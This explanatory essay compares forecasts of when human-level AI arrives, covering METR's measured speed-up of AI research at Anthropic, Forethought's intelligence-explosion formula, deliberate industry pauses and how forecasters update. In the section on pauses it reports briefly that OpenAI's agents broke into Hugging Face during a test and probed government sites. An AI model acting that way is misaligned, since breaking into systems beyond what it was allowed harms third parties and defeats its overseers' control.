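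The forecasters weighed the three measures, added their own judgement, and reached median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland also gave a 10% chance to a date after October 2070. The forecasters found it encouraging that the three measures gave similar dates, but the same people had chosen the inputs, and all three measures had risen during the same boom.

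They also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. Three months later, METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic led them to revise their forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, reached five months earlier than in the story. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

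All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down much. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Most of the change in their forecasts came from one report whose evidence outsiders largely cannot check.

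The model assumes that more and better research will supply whatever ideas are still missing. Kokotajlo thinks current methods may lack continual learning and data efficiency, but he is not sure AI needs either one in order to speed up AI research dramatically. If AI can do that without them, automated researchers could look for the missing ideas themselves. A sceptic would answer that finding such ideas is the part of research AI is least likely to automate.

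### Current dates

Other forecasters give much later dates, partly because they are forecasting something more demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked when most of its expert panel would agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about a "weakly general" system, which must pass tests that include school mathematics and an old video game. Another question is about a general system, which must also assemble a model car and pass as human under long questioning by judges.

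| Forecaster | When, in 2026 | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July | General AI | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | April–May | Better than top professionals | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel | April–May | Better than top professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

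The last two dates are conditional on the event happening before 2100, so they overstate how soon the forecasters expected it. The experts gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100, which makes their overall chance of seeing it by 2050 only about 40%. Experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI's recent test scores, which is a reason to shift their dates earlier, but doing well on a test is easier than succeeding in every profession.

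The definition of human-level AI can affect a forecast more than the choice of forecaster. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the same survey asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2116.

Forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. Moravec moved his from 2010 to 2040. The median date for human-level AI in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2056 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023. The AI Futures Project replaced its model at the end of 2025, and the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Kokotajlo's median then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. A forecaster whose dates shift by years within months should give a wide range,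 since the next revision may be just as large.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Most past trends in technology depended on a human workforce that grew slowly. If AI systems do the research, better AI means more researchers, and the trend could bend upwards. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this could continue without any new chips. The reasoning follows from Bloom and colleagues' formula for the growth rate, *a* × *S* / *A*^*β*, with *A* as the efficiency of AI software and *S* as the research effort. On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* grows in proportion to *A*. The formula becomes

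growth rate = *a* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

If *β* is below 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If *β* is above 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the supply of researchers, and progress slows.

When growth is steady, *β* equals the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of efficiency. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, and judges that research effort has probably grown more slowly. If the number of researchers doubled every year, for example, *β* would be 1/2. With AI doing the research, if one doubling of efficiency took six months, the next would take about four and the one after that three. At that pace, infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months, so some other limit would have to slow progress.

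Forethought discusses two such limits. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number at once. Each new generation of AI also takes months to train. More efficient software would ease both limits, but nobody knows by how much.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests how large these limits are. Staff who used its best unreleased model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence, Infobae reports. Even if they are right, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. If AI makes 45% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole goes only 1.7 times as fast. Making that 45% instantaneous would raise the figure to just 1.8. For research to go much faster, AI would have to take over more of the remaining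 work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

The case that Anthropic has sped up is fairly strong, and the size of the change surprised people who study the question. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

Whether the speed-up sustains itself is much less certain. Working twice as fast would make a company's trend line steeper, but a self-sustaining speed-up would make the line keep getting steeper. Todd thought it was too early to tell in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), because Claude Mythos was a single data point and might owe its performance to an unusually large increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures but attributed it to reasoning models,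 which can speed up progress without any feedback from AI research.

METR's later data resolve part of Todd's doubt, since they include several newer models and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted the details of what drives the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

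If a forecaster thinks human-level AI requires an idea nobody has had yet, the kind of work AI speeds up matters as much as the overall speedup. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and found that AI mostly assists human researchers. According to McCandlish's summary, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This is good evidence that AI speeds up routine work, but weaker evidence that it makes a new insight come sooner. AI may still help indirectly, because researchers who can test ten times as many ideas will probably find a good one sooner.

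### Deliberate pauses

Developers and governments can also slow a trend on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

In August, OpenAI announced that it would pause part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In late September it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

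A two-week pause is barely visible on a chart where the time horizon doubles every four months. A year-long pause across the industry would set the trend back about three doublings, although developers might recover some of them quickly if chip factories kept working and researchers kept having ideas. A pause by one company has less effect because the trend follows whichever company is ahead. It is hard to estimate the likelihood of a long pause from past data, since the industry has never had one. The AI Futures Project deals with this by forecasting what will happen if nobody slows down much. This is a sensible way to study the technology, but if a long pause is likely, readers who take the dates as plain predictions will expect human-level AI too early.

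### When present methods may or may not suffice

Much of the disagreement over dates comes down to whether present methods, with ordinary improvements, are enough. A forecaster can make this explicit by estimating the chance of human-level AI separately for each case. Suppose that the chance within five years is 60% if present methods suffice and 10% if they don't. The overall chance is

*p* × 60% + (1 − *p*) × 10%

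where *p* is the probability that present methods suffice. Someone who puts *p* at 80% gets 48% + 2% = 50%. Someone who puts it at 30% gets 18% + 7% = 25%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how two people can accept the same trend lines and the same waiting times and still differ by a factor of two. Extending METR's chart more carefully would improve the 60% and do little to settle *p*.

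Automated research would narrow the gap. If it raised the chance of finding a missing idea in time from 10% to 30%, the two forecasters' estimates would be 54% and 39%. The sceptic's estimate would rise much more because it depends more on the missing idea. A long pause would lower the chance in both cases.

Time will also change *p*, but slowly. If five years go by without human-level AI and without a pause, the forecaster who started at 80% should lower *p* to 64%, because that outcome is more likely if present methods fall short. The one who started at 30% should lower it to 16%. They would still disagree about whether present methods suffice, unless they had named in advance an ability that those methods should or should not produce along the way.
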